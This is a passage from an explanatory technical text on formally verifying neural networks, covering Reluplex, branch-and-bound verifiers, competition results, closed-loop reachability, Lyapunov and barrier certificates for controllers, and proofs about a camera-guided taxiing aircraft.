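This is 1 if all three terms are false and 0 otherwise. For "a or b or not c" it simplifies to ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 only when c is true and a and b are false. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of all the clause neurons, so y₁ ≥ 1 exactly when every clause is true.

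However, the inputs of a network can take any value between 0 and 1. If every variable is 0.5, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5, every clause neuron is 0, and any formula at all appears to have a solution. The remaining 2v neurons rule this out. For each variable they compute

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

which rises from 0 to 0.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. The second output, y₂, adds these up, and the condition y₂ ≤ 0 forces every variable to be exactly 0 or 1. (The formula that Katz and colleagues print for this step doesn't work, since it also admits x = 0.5. Replacing it with this one repairs the proof.)

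So an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly, and nobody has found a way to do that in half a century.

This result concerns the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. Four tools in the 2026 competition correctly solved all 100 SAT ReLU formulas, which have up to 100 variables and therefore up to 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments.

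### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Katz and colleagues built their verifier, Reluplex, on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. Simplex searches for values that satisfy a set of linear equations and keep every variable within its limits. It starts with values that satisfy the equations, then repeatedly moves a variable that is outside its limits back inside and adjusts others so that the equations still hold. It stops when every variable is within its limits or when no adjustment can bring one that is outside back in.

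Reluplex adds a pair of variables for each ReLU, h for its input and r for its output, and temporarily allows r to differ from max(0, h). Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny network with h₁ = x, h₂ = −x and y = r₁ + r₂. The query is whether some x between 0 and 1 makes y fall between 0.5 and 1.

Every variable starts at 0. This makes y too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 and raises r₁ to 0.5 to keep the sum correct. Now r₁ is 0.5 while h₁ is 0, which breaks the ReLU, so Reluplex raises h₁ to 0.5 and then x to match. That makes h₂ equal to −0.5, for which r₂ = 0 is already correct. All the constraints now hold, so x = 0.5 answers the query, and Reluplex found it without treating the positive and negative cases of any ReLU separately.

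Repairs can also repeat endlessly, so after five repairs to the same ReLU, Reluplex splits the problem into one case with h ≥ 0, where r = h, and another with h ≤ 0, where r = 0. Splitting on all 300 ReLUs at the start could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. In practice, splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often fixed the signs of all the others, because each split narrows the range of values the remaining neurons can take.

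General-purpose solvers did badly on these networks. Katz and colleagues tested five of them on eight simple queries with a four-hour limit. The best, the commercial optimiser Gurobi, solved three. It was quick when it didn't need to split a query into cases, but timed out whenever it did. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

The ten properties took far longer to check. Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex on 171 combinations of property and network. It proved the property in 130, refuted it in 36 and failed to finish in five. The finished runs took about ten days of computing in total. Property 1 took 1.5 million splits and 110 hours for the 41 networks on which Reluplex finished, and property 6 took 50 hours on a single network. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, with checks to keep the error small, so its proofs were not strictly guaranteed.

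Proof time depended heavily on the size of the input set. In a separate test, Katz and colleagues checked at five chosen points whether the advisory stays the same when each input moves by up to δ. At one of these points, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1.

### Branch and bound

Most verifiers now use branch and bound, which combines splitting with fast bounds like those used for image classifiers. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe it as working through a queue of subproblems. The verifier takes a subproblem from the queue and computes a bound. If the bound proves the property there, that subproblem is finished. Otherwise the verifier splits it in two and adds both halves to the queue. If the queue empties, the property holds everywhere. If the verifier finds a counterexample along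 the way, the search ends.

In the worked network, h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. Fixing the signs of both sums leaves four cases, each of them linear:

| Sign of h₁ | Sign of h₂ | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ ≥ 0 | h₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 |
| h₁ ≥ 0 | h₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| h₁ ≤ 0 | h₂ ≥ 0 | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| h₁ ≤ 0 | h₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

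In every case y is at most 2, which proves y ≤ 2.5. Branch and bound proves this with one fewer case. It splits on h₁ first. When h₁ ≤ 0, y equals ReLU(h₂), which the simplest interval bound limits to 2. When h₁ ≥ 0, the bound is still 3, so only this half needs a second split.

A verifier can also split the input ranges. Halving the range of x₁ gives two boxes. The linear upper bounds give y ≤ 4/3 where x₁ ≤ 0 and y ≤ 8/3 where x₁ ≥ 0. The second bound is slightly too high, so the verifier halves the range of x₂ in that box. When both inputs are between 0 and 1, h₁ can't be negative, so its ReLU is exact and the bound falls to 2.5. By symmetry, the box with x₂ between −1 and 0 also gives 2.5, which is just low enough to prove the property.

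Splitting on neurons must eventually end, because a network has finitely many ReLUs and the problem is linear once all their signs are fixed, but splitting on inputs may never end. For example, the stronger property y ≤ 2 is also true, as the four cases in the table prove. But in the corner box where both inputs lie between 1 − d and 1, the linear bound is 2 + d/2. This is above 2 however small the box becomes, so a verifier that splits only on inputs would go on forever.

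Input splitting works well on ACAS Xu because there are only five inputs. Halving all of them once gives 32 boxes, and cutting each into ten gives 100,000, which is manageable. For a CIFAR-10 image, halving each of the 3,072 inputs once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes, a number with 925 digits. A verifier can halve just a few of the inputs instead, but this hardly helps. If a neuron adds up its inputs with equal weights and ranges, halving one input narrows the range of the sum by a tenth when there are five inputs, but by only one part in 6,144 when there are 3,072.

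Splitting on a neuron makes one ReLU exact however many inputs the network has, so this kind of split is more useful for images. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to the method that builds these splits into its linear bounds. The difficulty is that a large classifier can have far more ReLUs whose input could be positive or negative than the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network.

### From days to seconds

The 2026 competition runs properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each of the other six properties on one network, which makes 186 queries. Each query has a limit of 116 seconds, so the whole set fits into six hours. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Six other tools solved at least 177, but two of them also returned some wrong answers.

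The competition's list of run times begins with 45 proved queries, which appear from their number and order to be property 1 on each of the 45 networks. PyRAT took less than three seconds on each, whereas Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours on the 41 it finished. Some of the gain comes from hardware, since PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics processor, but the difference is too large for that to be the main reason.

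ACAS Xu no longer distinguishes the best tools. Relusplitter, a newer benchmark, takes older queries, including some from ACAS Xu, and rewrites each network so that it computes the same function but has more ReLUs with an uncertain sign. PyRAT solved 94 of its 120 queries, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved them all. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends partly on how the function is written as a network.

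Research on branch and bound now focuses on avoiding repeated work. Ren and colleagues observed that the bound nearly always improves with each split along a branch. Their method therefore makes several splits at once, then searches for the first split at which the bound proves the property, instead of computing a bound after every split. On 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems, this reduced the average time by 17% to 30%, depending on the network.

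The verifier in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses work from earlier queries. Whenever it shows that some combination of ReLU signs can't contain a counterexample, it records that combination, called a conflict, and skips it in later queries. In the worked network, a search for y > 2.5 would record that h₁ ≤ 0 rules out a counterexample. This conflict still applies to a search for y > 2.7, or to any smaller square of inputs, but not to a search for y > 1.5, because y can reach 2 when h₁ ≤ 0. Elsaleh and colleagues prove that a conflict carries over whenever the new query concerns the same network and both its input set and its set of bad outputs lie inside the old ones.

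They tested this on 491 queries about a controller for docking spacecraft, all of which needed input splitting. The verifier reused the conflicts from each box in the smaller boxes split from it, and the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. On MNIST, where the verifier searched for the largest perturbation each image could withstand, the average fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds.

The same rule limits what the method could save on ACAS Xu. Conflicts from one of the 45 networks don't apply to the other 44, because the weights differ. Properties 1 and 2 cover similar input regions, but neither property's set of bad outputs contains the other's, so conflicts can't be reused between them either. The method can reuse conflicts only among the smaller boxes within a single query.

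### What the proofs leave out

The ten properties cover only the situations that somebody thought to write down, and six of them apply to just one network each. A network could satisfy all ten and still give a dangerous advisory in a situation they don't cover.

An engineer has to judge whether a counterexample reveals a fault in the network or in the property, because the property can also be wrong. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested. They judged the networks' behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Property 8 requires the network to advise "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory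 was "weak left". Its counterexample revealed a real fault in the network, confirming a disagreement with the lookup table that had already appeared in simulation. Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it.

The proofs also assume the five inputs are correct, whereas a real system estimates them from sensors. If the intruder is just inside the box for property 3 but the measured distance is just outside it, the proof doesn't cover the advisory that the network gives. If engineers know the largest possible error, they can widen the box by that amount and prove the property again, though this takes more computation. An error in the estimated time to loss of vertical separation can also make the system select a different network, which needs its own proof.

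The properties also don't cover what happens after the advisory. Property 5 requires the network to advise "strong right", a turn of 3 degrees per second, when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. A 90-degree turn at that rate takes 30 seconds, and the property doesn't account for a remote pilot who reacts late or an aircraft that turns more slowly.

Each property also concerns a single moment, while an encounter involves a series of advisories. A network that alternated between "strong left" and "strong right" while the intruder was straight ahead would satisfy property 3 every time, because it would never advise "clear of conflict". But the turns would cancel out, and the aircraft would fly on towards the intruder. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the advisories avoids a collision, which would take a closed-loop analysis of the whole encounter to answer.

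## Neural flight and vehicle controllers: proofs over time and over a whole state space

Each ACAS Xu advisory changes the position from which the network computes the next one, and even a strict limit on each output allows very different trajectories. For example, if a verifier proves that a car's network never commands more than 2 m/s² of acceleration, a car that accelerates at that rate for ten seconds still ends up 100 metres ahead of one that holds its speed.

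*Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) separates static properties, which relate one input to one output, from properties of a feedback loop, which concern a sequence of states. Engineers have two main ways to prove feedback-loop properties. They can track the set of possible states forward one control step at a time, or find a certificate, a function of the state whose behaviour over one step is enough to prove the property for all later steps.

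### Following the states forward

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe a closed loop by the equation

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + δ(F(xₜ) + G·u(xₜ) + ε)

Here xₜ is the state at step t, for example a list of positions and speeds, and δ is the length of a step. F gives the motion without any command. The network's command is u(xₜ), and the matrix G converts that command into motion. The disturbance ε, such as wind, can take any value in a stated set. The system is safe if every trajectory reaches a goal set within T steps and none is in an unsafe state at any step.

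Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every possible state after one step, uses that set as the starting point for the next step, and repeats this until step T. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, no trajectory reaches one by step T.

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance behind the one in front, is a standard test problem for this method. A version small enough to check by hand has two state variables. Let e be the number of metres by which the gap exceeds its 30-metre target, and s the speed in metres per second at which the gap is growing. With one step per second, suppose the network has learned to command an acceleration of u = 0.5e + s, so that the car speeds up when the gap is too large or widening. The next state is

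e′ = e + s and s′ = s − u = −0.5e

If both variables start between −4 and 4, this controller works well. Applying the two equations four times gives exactly −e/4 and −s/4, so every deviation shrinks to a quarter of its size in four seconds. But an analysis that stores one interval for e and one for s gives a very different picture:

| Seconds | Largest possible gap error (m) | Interval bound on it (m) |
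|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 19 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 35.5 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 66.25 |

After six seconds the bound exceeds 30 metres, so the analysis reports a possible collision, although the real gap never falls below 22 metres. The error comes from the wrapping effect, not from the network's output range, which the intervals gave exactly for each box of states. The wrapping effect also loosens interval bounds in deep networks. A closed loop repeats it at every control step, so here a loop that settles appears to diverge.

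The remedy is to track how later states depend on the first one. A verifier that unrolls four steps into one long calculation can find that the error is −e/4 and bound it by 1. The calculation contains one copy of the controller for each step, so fifty steps of a controller with 100 ReLUs would require 5,000 ReLUs.

Real dynamics also include curved functions, such as the sine of an aircraft's tilt. Akinwande and colleagues divide existing tools into two families. Propagative tools carry a set of states forward in time, in a form such as a polynomial, and lose too much precision. Combinatorial tools translate the network and the physics into one large optimisation problem, which keeps the dependencies but doesn't scale to large networks. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, puts linear bounds on both the physics and the network, then runs branch and bound on the unrolled loop. When a bound is too loose,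 CLIPPER can split either a neuron or the range of a state variable at some time step. Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier tools.

Checking the states only at the control steps can miss a collision. If two aircraft approach each other at 300 metres per second and receive one advisory per second, they move 300 metres closer between checks, so a collision can happen between two checks without being detected. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), which analyses ACAS Xu in closed loop, therefore also defines the states reachable over a whole interval of time and requires that none of them is unsafe.

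*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) found the networks of an early ACAS Xu prototype unsafe in closed loop. It used backward reachability, which starts from collisions and works out which earlier states could have led to them. If the search reaches a state in which an encounter may begin, it has found a possible failure. The method also rounds the state before the network receives it. This leaves finitely many possible inputs, so an engineer can run the network on each one instead of bounding its outputs.

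Run times depend heavily on the dynamics. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) timed several tools on systems whose motion is defined by a neural network, without a separate controller. The paper's own tool took 7 to 8 seconds to enclose ten seconds of a linear spiral's motion, and about 47 seconds to do the same for a nonlinear spiral. Flow*, an established reachability tool, took about 4 seconds on the linear spiral, but the paper lists no time for it on the nonlinear one.

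Forward reachability also usually covers only a limited time. A proof over ten seconds doesn't cover the eleventh unless the set of states at some step lies inside the set from an earlier step. In that case, the same argument can be repeated to cover all later times.

### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function measures how far a system is from its target in a way that guarantees progress. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the conditions for a system that moves in steps. Let π be the controller, f(x, u) the next state after command u, and x* the target. A function V is a Lyapunov function on a region around x* if

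V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x

V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every x other than x*

The first condition makes V positive away from the target, and the second makes it fall along every trajectory. For the cruise controller, V = (e + s)² + s² works. Putting in the next state gives

V′ = (0.5e + s)² + 0.25e² = 0.5e² + es + s² = V/2

so V halves every second, from every state. At the start it is at most 8² + 4² = 80. Since e² is never more than 2V, the gap error can never exceed √160, or about 12.6 metres. This is looser than the true maximum of 8, but it holds for all time, and it took one line of algebra about a single step.

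To turn this into a verification query, an engineer joins the controller, the dynamics and V into one function

F(x) = V(x) − V(f(x, π(x)))

and asks a verifier to prove F(x) > 0 over a region of states. All three parts can be neural networks, and together they form a longer network of the kind that linear bound propagation already handles. A general-purpose verifier such as α,β-CROWN can therefore answer the query by branch and bound. The function contains one copy of the controller, however long the system will run.

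A proof that covers only the square where e and s lie between −4 and 4 doesn't cover what happens after the corner e = s = 4, because the next gap error is 8. The usual solution is to use a region of the form V(x) < c that lies entirely inside the states the proof covers. Since V falls, a trajectory that starts in such a region can't leave it, provided that the proof also rules out a jump outside the covered states.

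A query may fail because V is a poor choice, even if the controller is safe. For example, the simpler candidate e² + s² rises from 32 to 68 in one step from e = s = 4, although the loop is stable. Such a counterexample shows that the certificate is invalid, but not whether the controller is safe. In practice, researchers train V as a network, often together with the controller, and use counterexamples to train it further.

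### The planar quadrotor

The LSNC-ReLU benchmark in the 2026 verification competition applies this to a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Its state has six variables: horizontal position, height and tilt, and the rate at which each changes. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, trained the controller and the Lyapunov function, and replaced the equations of motion with a shallow ReLU network that approximates them, so the query contains no sines or cosines.

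Each query covers a ring of states

c₁ < V(x) < c₂

with randomly chosen limits. The outer limit keeps the states inside the region for which the certificate is meant. The inner limit leaves out the neighbourhood of the target, where the fall in V becomes too small to prove. In the cruise-control example V falls by V/2, so a verifier whose bound is off by 0.01 can't prove any fall where V is below 0.02. Li, Zhong and colleagues deal with the same difficulty by allowing a tiny tolerance. With a ring, engineers need a separate argument for the states inside it, for instance one based on the linear behaviour of the system close to its target.

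Verifiers usually accept a box as their input set, so the ring has to become part of the condition on the outputs. A counterexample is then a state in the box for which V lies between c₁ and c₂ and the certificate fails. This makes the proof harder, because the verifier has to determine which parts of the box lie in the ring while it bounds everything else.

Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 queries, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. No other tool proved any of the queries, but NNV found nine of the counterexamples and PyRAT found eight, so most of the difficulty lay in the proofs. PyRAT had solved every ACAS Xu query in the same competition, so success on those networks does not reliably predict success on certificates.

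The 68 proofs don't combine into a guarantee for a whole flight region, because the rings are random samples. Covering a region would require a proof for every ring in a set that leaves no gaps between the region's edge and the neighbourhood of the target. A counterexample in one ring undermines the guarantee for every state further out, since a trajectory from there may have to cross that ring to reach the target.

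### Barrier functions

Many safety requirements concern avoiding something rather than reaching a target. Fink and colleagues give the example of a temperature that should settle near 30 °C and must never rise above 60 °C. A Lyapunov function suits the first requirement, and a barrier function suits the second.

A barrier function B is zero or positive at every permitted starting state, is negative at every unsafe state, and never goes from nonnegative to negative along a trajectory. On the cruise controller, B = 80 − V meets all three conditions. V is at most 80 at the start, so B is not negative there. At a collision, e is −30, so V is at least 450 and B is negative. Because V falls, B can only rise. An engineer can give a verifier these conditions as inequalities over a region of states, with no time horizon.

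The cersyve benchmark in the same competition contains nine control tasks with two to six state dimensions and requires proofs over the entire bounded state space. Each query has two inequalities. One requires every state the certificate accepts to satisfy the safety constraint, and the other requires the system to stay within the accepted set. Each task has a pre-trained certificate and a fine-tuned one. Three tools solved all 12 queries in the scored set, proving six and refuting six. That split would fit six tasks with one flawed and one repaired certificate each. CORA and PyRAT each missed one proof.

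For systems that move continuously rather than in steps, a verifier has to bound the rate at which B changes. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, use the condition

dB/dt + B ≥ 0 wherever B ≥ 0

At the edge of the accepted set, where B is 0, this prevents B from falling, so the state can't cross. Further inside, B may fall, but more and more slowly as the state approaches the edge.

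The rate dB/dt is the gradient of the network B multiplied by the system's velocity, and both factors vary with the state. Ordinary bound propagation gives bounds on a network's output, so Vertovec and colleagues extended it to the gradient. They then bounded the product with a standard device, the McCormick relaxation. If p is at least p₀ and q is at least q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) can't be negative, and multiplying out gives

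pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀

which is linear in p and q. When the resulting bound is too loose, their method cuts the region in two along its longest edge and tries again.

The new method certified all six test systems, which had two to four state dimensions, on an ordinary desktop computer with a 6 GB graphics card. The fastest proof took 1.66 seconds, while dReal, a solver that reasons about the nonlinear formulas directly, took 635 seconds for the same network. On two other systems dReal timed out, while the new method took 25 and 145 seconds.

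The guarantee is weaker for the two of the six systems that have a control input. For these, the condition requires only that some permitted command keeps the state safe, not that a particular neural controller chooses that command. Engineers can enforce the condition with a safety filter, which overrides the controller when its command would violate it.

### What more state variables cost, and what a learned model leaves out

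The slowest of the six proofs took 2,147 seconds and required examining 3,026,098 regions. The fastest required only 1,432, for a network of the same shape, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The slowest proof appears to be for the cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole, which is the only one of the six systems with four state variables. If the system in the fastest proof had two, its 1,432 regions correspond to about 38 divisions per variable, and dividing four variables that finely would produce about two million regions. The number of state variables can matter far more than the size of the network.

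At 20 pieces per dimension, the planar quadrotor's six dimensions would give 64 million regions, and the twelve of a quadrotor in full three-dimensional flight about 4 × 10¹⁵. Splitting only where the bounds are loose saves a great deal, and Vertovec and colleagues found that most of their splits fell where B or its safety condition was close to zero. But that boundary also gains dimensions as the state does. (For a controller that sees through a camera, the state isn't even the network's input.)

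Replacing the physics with a learned model makes the query easier, as it did for the planar quadrotor, but the proof then applies only to the model. In the 2022 reachability study, researchers ran the same cruise controller with the original equations of the car and with two models learned from simulation data. A proof for one of these three control loops doesn't hold for the others unless someone also bounds the difference between them.

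Such a bound weakens the guarantee by an amount that is easy to calculate in the cruise-control example. Suppose the model's prediction of the next gap can be wrong by up to half a metre. The real value of V after one step can then be as large as (√(V/2) + 0.5)², which is less than V only while V is above about 2.9. The controller still brings the car close to its target, but the proof now guarantees only that the gap settles within about 2.4 metres of 30, instead of converging to exactly 30.

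The half-metre error bound has to hold for every state in the region. Engineers normally estimate a learned model's error on a finite set of test data, so the proof again depends on sampling, which verification was supposed to avoid. They can avoid this only by proving an error bound, for example by comparing the model with known equations over the whole region.

### Proving the physics once

Differential dynamic logic can also provide a guarantee without a time limit. It is a formal language for proofs about systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion, and KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for it. The user first proves, from the equations of motion, that any controller is safe as long as its commands stay within certain limits. A neural network verifier then only has to prove that the network's commands stay within those limits.

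Consider a car heading for a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and its controller decides ten times a second. At speed v it needs v²/10 metres to stop. Before it accelerates, it must have enough room to do so for a tenth of a second and still stop afterwards. If d is the distance to the obstacle, this means

d ≥ 0.1v + 0.01 + (v + 0.2)²/10

At 20 metres per second the right-hand side is 42.8 metres. If the controller brakes fully whenever this condition fails, the car always has room to stop at the next decision, and so at every later one. This argument doesn't depend on the controller being a neural network, so the only property left to verify for the network is a static one with two inputs, that it commands full braking for every d and v that break the condition.

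The v² term causes difficulty in practice because the standard tools are built for linear conditions. In 2024, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer developed this combination for neural controllers and a way to handle such nonlinear conditions. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the prover to a neural controller for a car.

The approach suits systems that engineers understand well enough to write down safe limits by hand. It also assumes the physical constants are correct. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 66.7 metres to stop from 20 m/s, but a network that satisfies the proved condition can still begin braking at 42.8 metres.

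## An aircraft taxiing by camera: describing the set of possible images

Proofs about flight and vehicle controllers start from a box of states. A controller that steers by camera receives pixels instead, so an engineer has to specify which pixel patterns are possible. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established mathematical model exists for the images a system might encounter. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead". Such images also depend on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road.

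Researchers have studied this problem most closely on an aircraft taxiing down a runway. A camera on the right wing of a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan photographs the runway, and software shrinks each photograph to 8 × 16 grey pixels. From these 128 numbers, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline, in metres, and its heading error θ, the angle in degrees between its nose and the centreline. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle:

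φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

An aircraft that is 10 metres off the centreline and parallel to it therefore steers back at 7.4 degrees.

A perturbation ball describes this camera's images badly. Suppose the aircraft rolls forward while p and θ stay the same. The centreline is a row of dashes, so a pixel that showed white paint a moment ago may now show dark tarmac. If that pixel changes by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a ball around the first image contains the second only if ε is at least 0.5. But in a ball that large, each of the 128 pixels can change by 0.5 independently, so most of the images are noise that looks nothing like a runway. A ball small enough to exclude the noise would also exclude the second image.

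### A generator in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz (not Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex), Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a neural network that draws the image. They took 10,000 images of one 200-metre stretch of runway from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, with p between −11 and 11 metres and θ between −30 and 30 degrees. They used these to train a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two competing networks. The generator draws images, and the discriminator is trained to tell them apart from the training images.

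The generator G takes four numbers: p, θ and two latent variables, z₁ and z₂. The latent variables have no set meaning. During training they come to represent whatever differs between images taken from the same state, such as how much of a dash is visible. If C is the controller, joining the two networks gives

φ = C(G(p, θ, z₁, z₂))

This network has four inputs instead of 128. A proof about it covers every image G can generate, as in Fijalkow and Gupta's proposal for classifiers.

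The first generator was too complicated for most verifiers, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller one, with four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs, to copy its images. They also tried training a small generator directly against the discriminator, but it had mode collapse, a common failure in which a GAN produces only a few kinds of image that fool the discriminator. It seemed to produce only views from between the dashes.

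The proof divides the states into 128 × 128 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, a verifier based on DeepZ's zonotopes and branch and bound finds the smallest and largest steering angles over all states in the cell and all latent values. From these angles, the equations of motion give all the cells the aircraft could enter next. A cell is safe if no sequence of such moves leads off the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centreline.

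Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. The proof failed for states near an edge with the nose pointing outwards, where the aircraft probably can't turn in time. They also proved that if the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error of at most 10 degrees, it reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

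When Cai and colleagues repeated the second analysis, the original method's region settled after 22 seconds of taxiing and covered 661 cells. Their own method kept track of how the steering depends on the state and analysed two steps at a time. Its region settled after 26 seconds and covered 240 cells, so the original region was 175% larger than necessary. The joined network has since become a competition benchmark called LinearizeNN. Ladner and colleagues describe its task as proving that the network stays within a margin of simpler linear formulas.

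Both analyses let the latent variables take new values at every step, so the dashes can appear and disappear in any order, even though real dashes are evenly spaced. The proof therefore covers some impossible sequences of images, which makes it harder to complete but does not weaken its result.

### What the generator leaves out

The generator has four inputs, so it can produce at most a four-dimensional set of images in a 128-dimensional space. A little sensor noise will almost certainly move a real image out of that set. Strictly speaking, then, the proof covers almost none of the images a real camera would record.

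The generator was unlikely to reproduce any training image exactly, so for each one Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the nearest image the generator could produce from the same state, and measured the distance between the two. A distance of 1 could mean that one pixel had changed from white to black, though the difference was usually spread over the whole image. In the worst match for the generator they chose, the line at the runway's edge was at a slightly wrong angle. The worst match for the collapsed generator lacked large parts of the centreline dashes, so the measure detected the collapse.

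However, two images can be close and still make the controller steer differently. Katz and colleagues cite an earlier study of the taxiing problem that found sequences of image noise that made a network steer the aircraft off the runway. Their own proof doesn't rule this out, because the generator doesn't produce such noise. A stronger proof would cover a perturbation ball around every generated image, with a radius of at least the largest distance they measured. They left combining the generator with noise to future work. Even that proof would depend on distances measured on the training images, which came from a single stretch of runway.

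They also changed the input set after seeing their first verification results. The latent variables originally ranged from −1 to 1, but the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of that range. They cut the range to ±0.8, which had little effect on how well the generator matched the training images.

The change was reasonable, but this kind of correction catches only unrealistic images, which may make the proof fail and lead someone to look for the reason. When a generator leaves out realistic images, the proof gets easier, so nothing prompts anyone to look. The collapsed generator might well have given a cleaner proof, since the controller would have had fewer kinds of image to handle. A successful proof is therefore no evidence that the generator covers all realistic images.

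### Latent variables with a physical meaning

A range of ±0.8 on a GAN's latent variables doesn't correspond to any known range of weather or light. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) train a generator, which they call a world model, whose latent variables are physical quantities such as the lighting. The state determines the geometry of the image, and the latent variables rescale and shift its features. Rescaling multiplies two uncertain quantities, so the verifier bounds their product with the McCormick relaxation. A proof over a range of latent values then covers a stated range of conditions, if the model draws those conditions correctly.

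They compared both kinds of generator on simulated images held out from training. For taxiing, the small generator from 2021 had a root-mean-square pixel error of 0.0407, while a world model of almost the same size had an error of 0.0320. On a measure of structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, the small generator scored 0.849 and the world model scored 0.904.

Road scenes were harder to reproduce. Cai and colleagues had introduced a second test, in which a car must stop before it hits a stationary obstacle. On greyscale images of this scene, their GAN scored 0.449 for structural similarity and the world model scored 0.713. A proof about the braking car therefore applies to images that differ noticeably from the simulator's, which themselves only approximate a real road.

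The verification results for braking cover 10,000 cells of distance and speed, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second:

| Generator and study | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey GAN, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

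We can learn little about the controller from most of the failures, because in nearly a third of the grid the car starts too close and too fast for any controller to avoid the obstacle. The modelled car can slow down by at most 7.9 m/s², so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s.

For the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's attention-based perception network with a convolutional one, which is easier to verify. In a trial of about 10 GPU-hours, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with the original. But the convolutional network was less accurate, misjudging distances by 0.38 metres on average, compared with 0.17 for the original.

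### Describing a change to the image

Researchers can also describe how an image may change without modelling the whole scene. In a learned distribution shift, a generator takes an existing image and a short code for a type of change, such as blur, and produces the altered image. The verifier fixes the image and lets the code vary. This method covers changes too large for a useful perturbation ball, but only around particular images and only for changes that the generator has learned. The verification competition includes a benchmark of this kind, dist_shift.

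Geometry can replace some of the learning needed to describe the images a moving camera could record. MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, uses a dense three-dimensional map of a room to compute what the camera would record from slightly different positions. The network assigns an object one of 20 labels, and that label must stay the same while the camera moves along one axis or turns about another. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives typical limits of 0.00001 metres for movement and 0.00025 degrees for rotation.

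These movements are extremely small. If the 56-pixel-wide image spans 56 degrees, a rotation of 0.00025 degrees shifts it by one four-thousandth of a pixel. The specification is also much looser than it could be. It bounds each of the 5,376 colour values by the lowest and highest it reaches during the movement, and allows them all to vary independently within those bounds. The resulting box contains the single curve of images that the camera's movement produces, but also a great many images that no camera position would produce.

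Engineers could cover larger movements by combining proofs for many small, adjacent ranges. If each proof covers 0.00001 metres in either direction, covering a centimetre along one axis takes 500 proofs. If each covers 0.00025 degrees either way, covering one degree of rotation takes 2,000. But a real camera can move along three axes and turn about three, and covering every combination of a centimetre along each axis and a degree about each would take about 10¹⁸ proofs.

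*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) derives a formula that gives pixel values directly from the camera's pose. A homography relates two views of the same flat surface. It moves the point (x, y) in one image to

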